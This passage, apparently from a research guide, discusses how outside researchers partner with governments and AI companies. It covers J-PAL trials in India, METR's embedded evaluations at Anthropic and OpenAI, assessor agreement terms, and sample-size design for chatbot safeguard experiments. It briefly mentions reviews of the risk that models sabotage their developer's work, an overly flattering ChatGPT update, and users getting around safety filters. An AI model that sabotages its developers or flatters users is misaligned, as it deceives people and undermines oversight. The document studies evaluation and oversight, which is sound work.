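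J-PAL has worked with the government of Tamil Nadu, a state in southern India, under a general agreement since 2014. In one early trial, the state added a part-time worker to randomly chosen child-care centers, and Karthik Muralidharan and other economists found that the time spent on preschool teaching doubled.

Tamil Nadu's voters replaced the governing party in 2021. Such partnerships often end when the government changes, but within two months the new chief minister appointed Esther Duflo, a co-founder of J-PAL, to his economic advisory council. Duflo and others are now working with the state on the heart-screening tool described earlier. According to J-PAL, the project uses data from 30,000 diagnostic tests to develop a cheaper test for use at home. The state may get a way to find sick people who never visit a clinic, and the researchers get medical data and access to a health service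 that they could not have assembled themselves. J-PAL has also signed its first agreement specifically about AI, under which it will evaluate the AI projects of the government of Telangana, another Indian state.

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulates industrial pollution in a state in western India, had obvious reason to doubt its audit reports before any economist arrived. After a 1996 court ruling, many factories had to pay private auditors to measure their pollution every year, and each factory chose its own auditor. From 2009, Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the Board on a randomized trial of a different way to choose and pay auditors. The trial gave the Board independent measurements of factory emissions and gave the economists access to factories that no university could have inspected by itself. Some of the economists were still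 working with the Board a decade later, when it began testing a market in pollution permits.

### How officials undid a program in Rajasthan

Seva Mandir, a nonprofit in the Indian state of Rajasthan, had halved teacher absence in its own schools by monitoring teachers and tying their pay to attendance. In 2004 it began negotiating with the government to try something similar with nurses in Udaipur District, where the smallest public health centers were closed 56% of the time. In early 2006 the district administration ordered every nurse to be at her center on Mondays. Seva Mandir installed time clocks at 33 randomly chosen centers with a single nurse, and 39 others formed the control group. A monitored nurse who missed more than half of the Mondays in a month would lose pay for each absence. If she missed more than half for a second month, the government would suspend her.

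Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008), in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, used unannounced visits to find out who was there.

| Period | Monitored nurses present on Mondays | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| May to October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| November 2006 to June 2007 | 43% | 43% |

Visits to the control group didn't begin until September 2006, so the 30% figure is based on only two months of data. But the decline among monitored nurses is clear, and by July 2007 only about a quarter of them were turning up on Mondays.

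Officially recorded absences didn't rise, but nurses claimed more "exempt days" for work outside the center, such as surveys and immunization, which nobody could easily check. They also reported more broken clocks, some of which looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. Only the local health officials who supervised the nurses could confirm the exempt days, and these officials also decided whether to cut the nurses' pay. The officials either invented reasons for nurses to be away or accepted reasons the nurses invented. Seva Mandir sent the district's chief medical officer graphs of the increase in exempt days, with no apparent effect. When the researchers asked the local officials for their lists of exempt days, the officials refused to share them.

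The head of the district had wanted the incentives, so the health officials probably couldn't refuse them, but the officials were the ones who had to deal with angry nurses. The rule asked nurses to come to work only half the time. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that openly canceling it would have been embarrassing, so the officials left it in place and stopped it from having any effect. Patients didn't object, perhaps because most had already given up on the public clinics. Patient visits hadn't increased even when the nurses were coming to work.

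The plan had worked in Seva Mandir's schools, where the same organization employed and monitored the teachers, but in the health centers it relied on officials who had never wanted it. The same could happen at an AI company. A chief executive might agree to test a stricter safety filter, while the product staff who hear from annoyed customers keep granting exemptions and every report to the researchers still lists the filter as switched on.

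This is why Glennerster advises researchers to build relationships at many levels of an organization and to explain the reasons for the experiment's rules to its staff. In one trial in Bangladesh, the partner's employees noticed girls from other communities attending a program meant only for the treatment group. Without prompting, they explained to the communities that this could ruin the comparison.

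### METR's route into AI companies

No AI safety group has yet been through all these steps with a company, but METR has come closest. It began in 2022 as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and in early 2023 it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release. These exercises were informal. The GPT-4 testers, for instance, could not fine-tune the model and never had the version the public received.

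Besides testing models, METR prototyped an approach in which a developer plans stronger safeguards in advance and introduces them as its models become more capable. Many AI developers have since adopted policies based on this idea. Like the database work in Peru, the approach helped companies with a problem they already had.

The next step was to review the companies' own arguments that their models were safe. In October 2025 METR published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. Such a review can require more trust than testing a model, because reviewers may need to see confidential evidence behind the company's conclusions. A year later METR's staff were working with Anthropic's internal tools. The process, from the first tests to employee-like access, took about three and a half years.

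METR has worked hard to show that it can keep secrets. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda," which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which company made it. Only the researchers testing a model can see its outputs. New employees practice answering awkward questions, and the organization keeps a log of slips and near misses. Staff may use only public information when they comment on AI companies. This rule protects the companies, but it often prevents the outsiders who know most about a company from saying anything that isn't already public.

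METR doesn't accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones, although it does accept large amounts of free model use. It has worked with five competing companies, so losing one of them wouldn't end its work. MineduLAB's academics could also have moved to other countries, but the lab's own staff had only one ministry to work with.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside researchers depend on employees who talk to them, which can be risky for those employees. News broke in early October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked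 on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

The two sides give very different accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied, as quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email, but that it had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. In a joint letter, the three denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. The letter also said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers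 in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly broke its rules on sensitive information. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation, and it said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It gave no details that would let an outsider judge who was right.

The three feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR or to narrow outside assessors' access. OpenAI has kept working with METR, which it named as one of its embedded assessors six weeks later. It may have narrowed access, however, given the complaint that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees.

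Even if OpenAI's accusations are correct, other employees may now decide that it is safest to tell outside researchers nothing. A partnership that relies on one helpful contact is fragile in any organization. At an AI company, researchers should have several contacts and get the company to put in writing what those contacts may share, which protects the employees as much as the research.

### How AI companies differ from governments

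Much of the advice about governments applies unchanged to AI companies. They also have enthusiastic leaders and reluctant middle managers, their staff leave, and an easy first question is less threatening than a hard one. But their reasons for cooperating or refusing are often different.

Unlike an education ministry that publishes a failed trial, an AI company that publishes evidence of harm may lose customers to a competitor that never looked for any. This is a reason to invite several companies into the same experiment, so that none of them looks bad merely for taking part. Competition also makes secrecy more important. Peru's ministry could let academics discuss its plans with colleagues abroad, but someone who has worked inside an AI company knows things that its competitors would pay for.

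Companies also move faster than governments. Glennerster describes a trial in Indonesia in which the government took about a year to go from designing the experiment to giving 66 million people ID cards for subsidized rice, which is quick for a government. An AI company can release several new models in that time. If a partnership took as long to set up as MineduLAB did, the product it planned to study would be gone before the research began. Researchers could agree on general terms with the company first, so that each new trial doesn't need its own negotiation. They could also choose questions that will still matter after a model is replaced, such as whether users learn to get around a safeguard.

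Governments have to answer to voters, legislators and auditors, and in many countries they must release documents on request, whereas private companies have no general duty to explain themselves to the public. In practice the difference can be small, as the missing lists of exempt days in Rajasthan suggest. Glennerster also warns that governments can break agreements without being punished, for example by spending the money set aside for a trial's final survey on something else. Researchers could sue a company for breaking a contract, though a small nonprofit might not want to sue the only organization that can give it access.

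Researchers also bring something different to an AI company. J-PAL and IPA offered Peru's ministry skills it was short of, but the leading AI companies already employ plenty of statisticians and have far more data than any outside group. An outsider can mainly offer them credibility, which a company gains only if the public believes the outsider would have published a bad result.

Companies should be much easier than governments to persuade to run randomized experiments. Governments often need convincing that it is fair to give a program to some people and not others, and France had to change its constitution before it could run randomized trials of public programs. Technology companies already show different versions of a product to random groups of users and keep the one that does better.

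They don't always measure what a safety researcher would want to know. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it made the chatbot too flattering. The company had tried the update beforehand on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. People may well like flattery, so a test of what users prefer was unlikely to reveal the problem.

A good first request to an AI company might therefore be to add a measurement to an experiment it is already planning. If the company is about to test a warmer personality on some of its users, researchers could ask it to check how often each version agrees with false statements, and to survey a sample of both groups a month later. The company wouldn't have to make any product changes it hadn't already planned. The danger is that the partnership never moves beyond such requests, much as MineduLAB struggled to move beyond text messages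 and videos.

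## Writing the agreement: access, publication and control of the experiment

Once a company has agreed in principle to work with outside researchers, the two sides have to write down what the researchers may see, what they may publish and who controls the experiment. It is best to do this before anyone knows the result, because a company will find it harder to promise that researchers can publish whatever they find if it has already read a draft that blames its product for making some users worse off.

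Economists have written agreements like this with governments for years, while AI companies published their first terms for embedded assessment only in the autumn of 2026. Those terms cover examinations of models, not experiments on the public, but such an experiment would need most of the same clauses and a few more.

### The terms of 2026

METR has a team of six at Anthropic, and Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Transluce published its own account of its terms with OpenAI, and Mowshowitz quotes the rules that Apollo Research announced for its reports.

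| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove non-public information | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
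| Employees' statements | METR held about 15 interviews for its November assessment | Apollo may publish them only if OpenAI formally attests to them or Apollo can establish the finding independently | Transluce's announcement mentions no rule |
| Unreleased models | METR used data on them, subject to redaction | Apollo will report on how models behave in use inside OpenAI | Transluce may study at least one but may not publish results about internal-only models |
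| Disclosing the limits | METR may disclose that Anthropic redacted material and whether its findings depended on it | Apollo may explain how redactions and refused attestations affect its conclusions | Transluce may disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI's other two assessors, METR and Goodfire, have different kinds of work. METR plans to do two assessments. OpenAI has picked the training run for the first, but METR sets its own priorities within that run and can revise its searches and tests as it learns more. Goodfire will publish some of its findings as the work goes on.

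No industry rule sets these terms. When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, it noted that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The closest is AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations. Transluce will use AEF-1 in its final report to document the conditions it worked under. If other assessors did the same, readers could compare companies' terms without piecing them together from announcements and social media posts.

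### Scope of access

An agreement can list what the researchers may see, or it can give them broad access and list the exceptions. Companies' lawyers will probably prefer the first. Transluce's list includes a handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests, many old transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. A list like this protects secrets and leaves little to argue about later. But outsiders have to write it before they know what the company has, so they won't ask for a database of user complaints, for example, if nobody tells them it exists.

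Broad access solves that problem, but it is easy to promise in vague terms. Altman's pledge of "employee-like access" didn't specify which of an employee's many permissions he meant, and critics felt misled when internal messages weren't included. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to highly sensitive internal tools and models, NPR reported. Her statement and the critics' complaint could both be true. Mowshowitz was glad the program existed, since nobody had forced OpenAI to create it, but thought it clearly fell short of the pledge. OpenAI presented the program as meeting a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

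During the study at Anthropic, even METR did not have unrestricted use of the company's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Combining the two approaches makes sense. The agreement lists the systems that the researchers can use from the first day and sets a deadline for answering further requests. The list includes the routine systems, which matter most for an experiment: the record of who got which version, the logs that show whether the change appeared on the screen, and the definitions behind every number on the company's dashboards.

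### Choosing and paying the researchers

OpenAI has to approve each member of Transluce's embedded staff and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. A company that gives outsiders access to its unreleased models can reasonably ask for this. But "confidentiality" is broad enough that the company could use it to exclude someone who has criticized it in public. The company may never need to reject anyone, because a group that wants the work will avoid proposing people it expects the company to refuse. An agreement can't do much about this self-censorship, but it can require written reasons for each rejection and let the group publish the number of rejections.

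Evaluators can also have conflicts of interest. Anthropic says that they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which in other industries stop people from moving straight from judging a company to working for it. According to Mowshowitz, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had said no. Declining that much money is evidence of independence, but readers of an assessment would want to know about such talks while they were going on. An agreement could require both sides to disclose them.

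The simplest rule on payment is to take none. METR and Transluce both follow it, though they accept help in kind. METR used its free access to Anthropic's models mostly to analyze data, and OpenAI is covering Transluce's computing costs and providing devices and desks. Free computing is less worrying than a fee because it doesn't become anyone's personal income. It can still create dependence if a group assumes it will continue when planning later research.

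Anthropic pays Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic, when announcing this arrangement, said pooled or government funding would be better. Large assessments need many people, and philanthropy may not cover them all. If a company pays, it should agree to the whole fee in advance so that an unwelcome finding can't reduce it.

The most important expense in an experiment often comes at the end. If researchers plan to survey users six months after a change, including people who have since left, someone has to protect the survey money until then. Governments have sometimes spent such money on other things. An outside funder should therefore hold the survey budget, while the company pays for its own engineers.

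### Talking to employees

Apollo's rule on employees is the most restrictive of the published terms. OpenAI approves certain employees in advance, and if any other employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo needs either a formal statement from OpenAI or independent proof before it can publish what an employee told it. Sydney Von Arx, the critic quoted earlier, told NPR that employees are valuable to outside researchers because "they help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can ask the company for statements about things they have learned informally.

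One argument for attestation is that an engineer's casual remark may be out of date or wrong, so readers can rely more on a statement the company has formally endorsed. Attestation also keeps the engineer from unintentionally becoming a spokesperson for the company.

But an engineer who thinks something has gone wrong can't raise it with the assessors unless OpenAI has already approved her or finds out that she is talking to them. The dismissals in October have probably made engineers less willing to do so. If OpenAI declines to attest to what she said, Apollo can report that it declined, but readers may learn very little about the problem itself.

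Employees often know things about an experiment that the data doesn't show. Suppose an engineer mentions that a break reminder stopped appearing on Android phones for ten days. Under a rule like Apollo's, the researchers could publish this if they found the gap in the logs themselves, so good access to logs makes the rule much less harmful. A better rule would let researchers talk to anyone except those on a short list, keep sources' names confidential and give the company a week to correct factual errors.

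### Advance review

Nearly every partner wants to read a report before the public does. The agreement can let the partner comment, give it time to fix problems, or let it block publication.

Comments usually improve a report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) that Anthropic's feedback had led METR to clarify some wording and improve its methodology. Before METR got its new access, it had agreed to let Anthropic review the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the report entirely but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

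Published reviews are a biased sample, much like users who turn on a break reminder, because a review that a company vetoed would not be published. They therefore can't show that vetoes are harmless. Jurkovic and colleagues expected future work to have different terms, and Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's risk conclusions in the arrangement it announced that month.

A publication delay that gives the company time to fix problems is easier to defend. If researchers discover how to get around a safety filter, the company should be able to repair it before anyone reads the instructions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI included such a period among seven principles for outside assessors that it published in September. The danger is that the delay has no end date. Even four months may amount to a veto if the company replaces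 its models every few months, because it can then dismiss the report as being about an old product.

The company should also have to wait before announcing results. Otherwise it could publish an encouraging early result in a blog post while the researchers are still checking it.

### Redaction

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. Anthropic explained that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the evidence to outsiders and let them publish their conclusions.

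Deciding what counts as secret is difficult because almost everything an embedded researcher learns is non-public. A right to remove "non-public information" could therefore cover almost any finding. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI also can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. This principle is useful to have in writing, but it depends on the company's motive, which is hard to prove because a company that dislikes a finding can usually point to something confidential in the evidence for it.

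A list of permitted reasons for redactions would work better, such as protecting personal data, trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. Sending the full report to someone who can act on it would also help. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety work. The committee can then see whether a redaction hides something important, though the public still can't.

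Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This ban keeps competitors from learning what OpenAI has built, but the newest risks may well appear in models the public hasn't seen, as they did in the Hugging Face break-in. Transluce could then report those risks only to OpenAI. The ban would do less damage if it expired when OpenAI released the model, or after a year if OpenAI hadn't released it by then.

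J-PAL and IPA usually start from a stronger position. Their researchers expect to publish whatever the result, and the partner can comment on the draft but can't block publication. A nervous partner can sometimes remain anonymous. This freedom allowed Banerjee and colleagues, for example, to name the district in their paper on nurses in Rajasthan and describe how its health officials had undermined the program. Both organizations also publish anonymized data from many of their trials so that other economists can redo the analysis. They mainly have to protect people's personal information, because partners such as education ministries have few trade secrets.

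AI companies won't accept all of this for assessments of how they train models, but they could accept most of it for an experiment on a public product. Anyone can already see a break reminder, and a competitor would learn little about OpenAI's methods from reading that it lowered distress by 0.4 percentage points. The data would be harder to publish than data from a school trial, since people's conversations with a chatbot can identify them even without their names. The researchers could release counts and survey scores instead of the conversations.

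### How the terms worked in METR's November assessment

The most informative test of these terms so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5. METR's staff conducted interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing, employees' use of AI, and the performance of released and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration.

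METR could publish this conclusion, and AP (2026) reported it nationally the same day. NPR later reported that the conclusion had raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI on its own, and that some people were calling for new regulation.

METR could also disagree with its host. On the same day, it published a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), under the same redaction rules. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning, a view that a company with a veto might have wanted to remove.

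Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR used its right to describe the gaps and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some gaps were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it meant.

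Readers most need to see evidence for themselves when it is ambiguous, as the part of the assessment that Anthropic didn't redact shows. METR's main estimate, based on an index of benchmark scores, was that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure was 1.4, which might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Bot Mutiny and Lorica could both report this range. A skeptical reader can decide that 1.4 is nearer the truth, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can judge the redacted evidence in this way.

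Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had set a higher standard in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra accepted that readers would have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argued that they shouldn't have to trust the evaluators' judgment on difficult scientific questions. Published evidence lets competing companies learn from each other's safety work, which they can rarely discuss in private. It brings in scientists who don't profit from faster progress. It also shows which evaluators are competent, so that a company can't get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra thought METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had come close to this standard, even though METR didn't publish its prompts or code. The November assessment fell further short of it, through no fault of METR's.

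Anthropic's reason may have been sincere. The subject was the speed of its own research, so the best evidence was bound to be valuable to competitors. This also limits what we can learn from the episode about experiments, where the best evidence is usually a comparison between two groups of users.

### Disputes and exit

The two sides need a way to settle disputes. Transluce takes complaints about access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, though it can also go to the committee directly. This prevents the team under assessment from making the final decision, but everyone who handles the complaint belongs to OpenAI or the foundation above it. Delay is also a problem, since a dispute that takes three weeks to settle uses up half of a six-week pilot. Naming an outside arbitrator in advance would help with both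 problems, and adding any lost days to the end of the pilot would also help.

The company's power to end the partnership is harder to fix. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it at any time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges replied that a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges is right about this, and no contract with a company can give a nonprofit the authority of a regulator.

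A contract can make leaving slower and more public by requiring notice and a joint statement of the reasons, and by letting the researchers publish what they have found up to that point. A regular schedule also helps, because people would notice if a company took part every spring and then stopped. METR designed the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* so that it could be repeated periodically without waiting for a new model.

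Short pilots avoid the question because the company can decline to renew them. Transluce will probably be writing its first report while negotiating the terms of the fuller assessment planned for 2027.

### What an experiment needs as well

An assessor mostly examines things that already exist, whereas an experiment requires the company to keep doing something inconvenient for months. The company can ruin the result even if it hides no documents. Five further clauses would guard against this.

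Companies already have software that divides users into groups, and researchers can use it for random assignment as long as nobody can choose which group a particular user joins. The software can add a random string of characters to each account number and hash the result to a number from 0 to 99. Accounts with numbers below 50 get the change being tested. If the company fixes the list of eligible accounts first, and the researchers choose the string without seeing the list, neither side can control who goes into which group. The researchers can later repeat the calculation to check the assignments. This fails if product managers can still move users by hand, for example to placate an important customer, so the company should record every exception and keep the moved users in the data under their original group.

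The agreement should keep both groups going for a set minimum period. Otherwise, the company may end the experiment after two weeks of good results and give the feature to everyone, which would destroy the comparison group. If the question is whether users learn to get around a filter, two weeks may be too short to tell. The agreement shouldn't bar the company from launching a new model during the minimum period, and probably couldn't, but the company could launch it for both groups on the same day.

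**Notice of other changes.** The agreement should require the company to tell the researchers about other product changes that reach both groups during the experiment, and should let the researchers veto changes that reach only one. A change that reaches both groups leaves the comparison fair, but it may alter the effect being measured. If a trial of break reminders had been running when OpenAI briefly released an overly flattering ChatGPT update, the researchers would have needed to know the dates to interpret unusual data from that week. A change that reaches only one group is much worse, because no analysis can separate its effect from that of the reminders. This would happen if, for example, only the people with reminders also got a warmer voice. Urgent security repairs should be exempt, provided the company sends the researchers the details the same day.

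**Data in escrow.** Every week, the company would deposit a copy of the assignment list, the outcome data and the code that produced them with a third party, who would hold it for both sides in case they fell out. In Rajasthan, officials refused to hand over the lists of exempt days, and the researchers had no other copy. A company might also routinely delete old logs before anyone asks for them. The drawback is the privacy risk, because a store of sensitive records attracts thieves, so the deposit should leave out the text of conversations wherever counts or scores are enough.

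**Stopping rules.** Either side should be able to stop an experiment that is hurting people. Stopping because the results look good can produce false findings. Suppose that a feature does nothing, and that the company tests for a difference every week for ten weeks, using the usual threshold that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If it stops the first time it finds a difference, it has about a 19% chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist. The two sides can reduce this risk by fixing the dates of any early checks in advance and requiring much stronger evidence at each. A company could also claim to be protecting users when it is protecting itself, so stopping early should never cancel publication.

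A small research group is unlikely to get every clause it wants. The right to publish the main result and control over random assignment are probably worth refusing a partnership over, since an experiment without them may be worse than none. Most other clauses are negotiable. The table provides a starting draft, and the two sides would adjust its time limits to suit the experiment.

| Clause | Draft term |
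|---|---|
| Access | The company opens the listed systems on the first day and answers further requests in writing within five working days |
| Staff | The company may reject a researcher only for a security risk or a conflict of interest, and gives its reason in writing |
| Payment | An outside funder pays the researchers and holds the survey budget. The company pays for engineering and computing |
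| Employees | Researchers may speak in confidence to anyone not on a short list of exceptions |
| Advance review | The company has 30 days to comment, whatever the result. It may ask for 30 more only to repair a security flaw |
| Redaction | The company may remove personal data, trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but not the size of the main effect. The researchers mark every cut and explain how it affects their conclusions |
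| Disputes | An arbitrator chosen in advance decides within ten working days |
| Exit | Either side gives 60 days' notice and states its reasons publicly. The researchers may publish what they have |
| Assignment | The researchers supply the random string after the company fixes the list of accounts |
| Minimum run | Both groups continue for at least 12 weeks |
| Other changes | The company gives two weeks' notice of changes to both groups and needs consent for a change to only one |
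| Escrow | The company deposits data and code with a third party every week |
| Stopping | Either side may stop the experiment to prevent harm. Otherwise it stops only under rules written before it begins |

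## Designing an experiment on an AI system in use

Suppose a company notices that some people keep asking its chatbot about the same health worry. A man with a headache asks whether he has a brain tumor, feels better when the chatbot tells him it's unlikely, and asks again an hour later. The company suspects that repeated reassurance prolongs the worry. It defines the harmful pattern as raising the same worry on at least 20 days out of 84, and about 0.5% of its users meet this definition.

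The company's engineers build a safeguard. When the chatbot detects the pattern forming, it stops repeating its reassurance, mentions that the question has come up before and suggests seeing a doctor or therapist. The company would consider the safeguard worthwhile if it cut the share of users with the pattern by a tenth, to 0.45%, and has agreed to let outside researchers help test whether it does. The company's customers include members of the public and employers who buy the chatbot for their staff.

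### Messages, users, workplaces or regions

The researchers could switch the safeguard on or off at random for each message, user, workplace or region. The choice of unit depends mainly on interference, which occurs when one unit's treatment affects another unit's outcome. A control group is supposed to show what would have happened without the safeguard, which it can't do if the safeguard has affected it too.

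Randomizing messages would produce the most data, because one person may send hundreds. But if the safeguard applies to the man's question at 9:00 but not at 9:05, he can ask again and get his reassurance, and the safeguard has then caused an extra message in the control group. The pattern is also invisible in any single message. OpenAI describes a similar difficulty with its safeguards against self-harm, where the signs of risk can be subtle and scattered across a conversation. Randomizing messages suits effects that can be measured in a single reply, such as whether a new instruction reduces factual errors.

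Randomizing users avoids this problem, as long as someone with two accounts gets the same version on both. It works well when people use a chatbot alone and don't discuss it.

Colleagues may discuss it, however. Suppose Ana's chatbot has the safeguard and her colleague Ben's doesn't. If Ana tells Ben that constant checking feeds the worry, Ben may check less, and the experiment will underestimate the benefit. But if Ana borrows Ben's account to get her reassurance, her record improves and his gets worse, so the safeguard seems to work although nobody is better off.

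Giving everyone in a workplace the same version prevents both errors. J-PAL suggests two other ways to deal with interference. Researchers can leave a buffer between the groups, for example by excluding workplaces that share a building. They can also vary the share of people treated, so that some workplaces have no safeguard, some have it for half their staff and some have it for everyone. They can then measure the spillover by comparing the untreated staff in half-treated workplaces with staff in workplaces that have no safeguard.

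Assigning whole regions to each condition makes sense when an effect spreads through local news, or when the outcome exists only for a region, such as calls to a public health line. Grouping users is harder on social networks because friendships cross workplaces and towns. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) presents one attempt to group users on social platforms so that spillover stays inside the groups. A chatbot company usually doesn't know who its users' friends are, so it couldn't easily form such groups.

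The unit of randomization also affects who takes part. In August 2025 METR began a second trial of whether AI speeds up experienced software developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of the developers surveyed had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others refused to join, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among new recruits, AI appeared to save 4% of the time, but the plausible range was from 15% saved to 9% lost. METR thought the true saving was probably larger.

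Randomizing developers instead of tasks would remove the incentive to hold back particular tasks. But METR expected that even more people would refuse to take part, and that the trial would be worse at detecting an effect. A company that changes its own product has an advantage because its users don't have to submit each conversation for random assignment.

### How many users the experiment needs

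Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when a safeguard does nothing, and want an 80% chance of detecting the effect they care about if it exists. The second figure is the experiment's power. For an outcome that each user either has or doesn't have, the number needed in each group, or arm, is:

n per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of users with the pattern in the control group and p₂ is the share in the safeguard group. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square brackets contain the random variation in the outcome. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of users. In the example:

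n per arm = 7.84 × (0.004975 + 0.004480) / 0.0005² ≈ 297,000

The experiment therefore needs about 594,000 people. Roughly 1,485 people in the control group would show the pattern, compared with 1,337 in the safeguard group, so the result depends on a difference of about 150 people.

| Share with the harm in the control group | Reduction to detect | Users per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | 1,560 |
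| 0.5% | 50% | 9,400 |
| 0.5% | 30% | 29,500 |
| 0.5% | 10% | 297,000 |
| 0.15% | 10% | 992,000 |
| 0.07% | 10% | 2.1 million |

The last two rows use real estimates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports about 0.15% for signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, and the same for emotional dependence. More people would show such signs at some point in twelve weeks than in a single week, so a real trial might need fewer users than the table shows.

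Splitting a study the size of the 981-person ChatGPT study in half would give two arms of about 490 people. Only two or three people in the control group would show the pattern. Even if the safeguard eliminated it, the researchers would probably see about three cases against none, which could easily be chance. For a statistically significant result on a standard exact test, they would need at least six against none, which would happen only about 4% of the time.

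Most experiments on AI and people are no bigger than this. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who had run trials of whether AI helps people perform tasks. The median trial they discussed had 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. Outsiders can go somewhat further with good software. *Pairit* (Ju and Aral, 2026) describes live experiments with 2,234 and 2,500 recruited participants on a platform that Ju and Aral's own company maintains. These samples are large enough to study common outcomes or detect large effects, but not to detect a 10% change in something rare. A partner with many users could provide a large enough sample. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users when The Decoder reported the figures above, and 594,000 people would be less than 0.1% of them.

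Randomizing workplaces raises the number again. Colleagues tend to resemble each other, so 50 people from one workplace provide less information than 50 strangers. The intra-cluster correlation (ICC) measures this resemblance. It is the share of all the variation in an outcome that lies between workplaces rather than within them. J-PAL's *Power calculations* gives the multiplier for groups of m people:

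1 + (m − 1) × ICC = 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98

With 50 people per workplace and a correlation of 0.02, the experiment needs about 588,000 users per arm, or nearly 12,000 workplaces. The correlation is a guess until somebody measures it. Jakiela's *Clustering* lists values of 0.01 for small-business assets and 0.04 for bank borrowing across neighborhoods in Hyderabad, India. With those values, the experiment would need about 443,000 or 879,000 users per arm.

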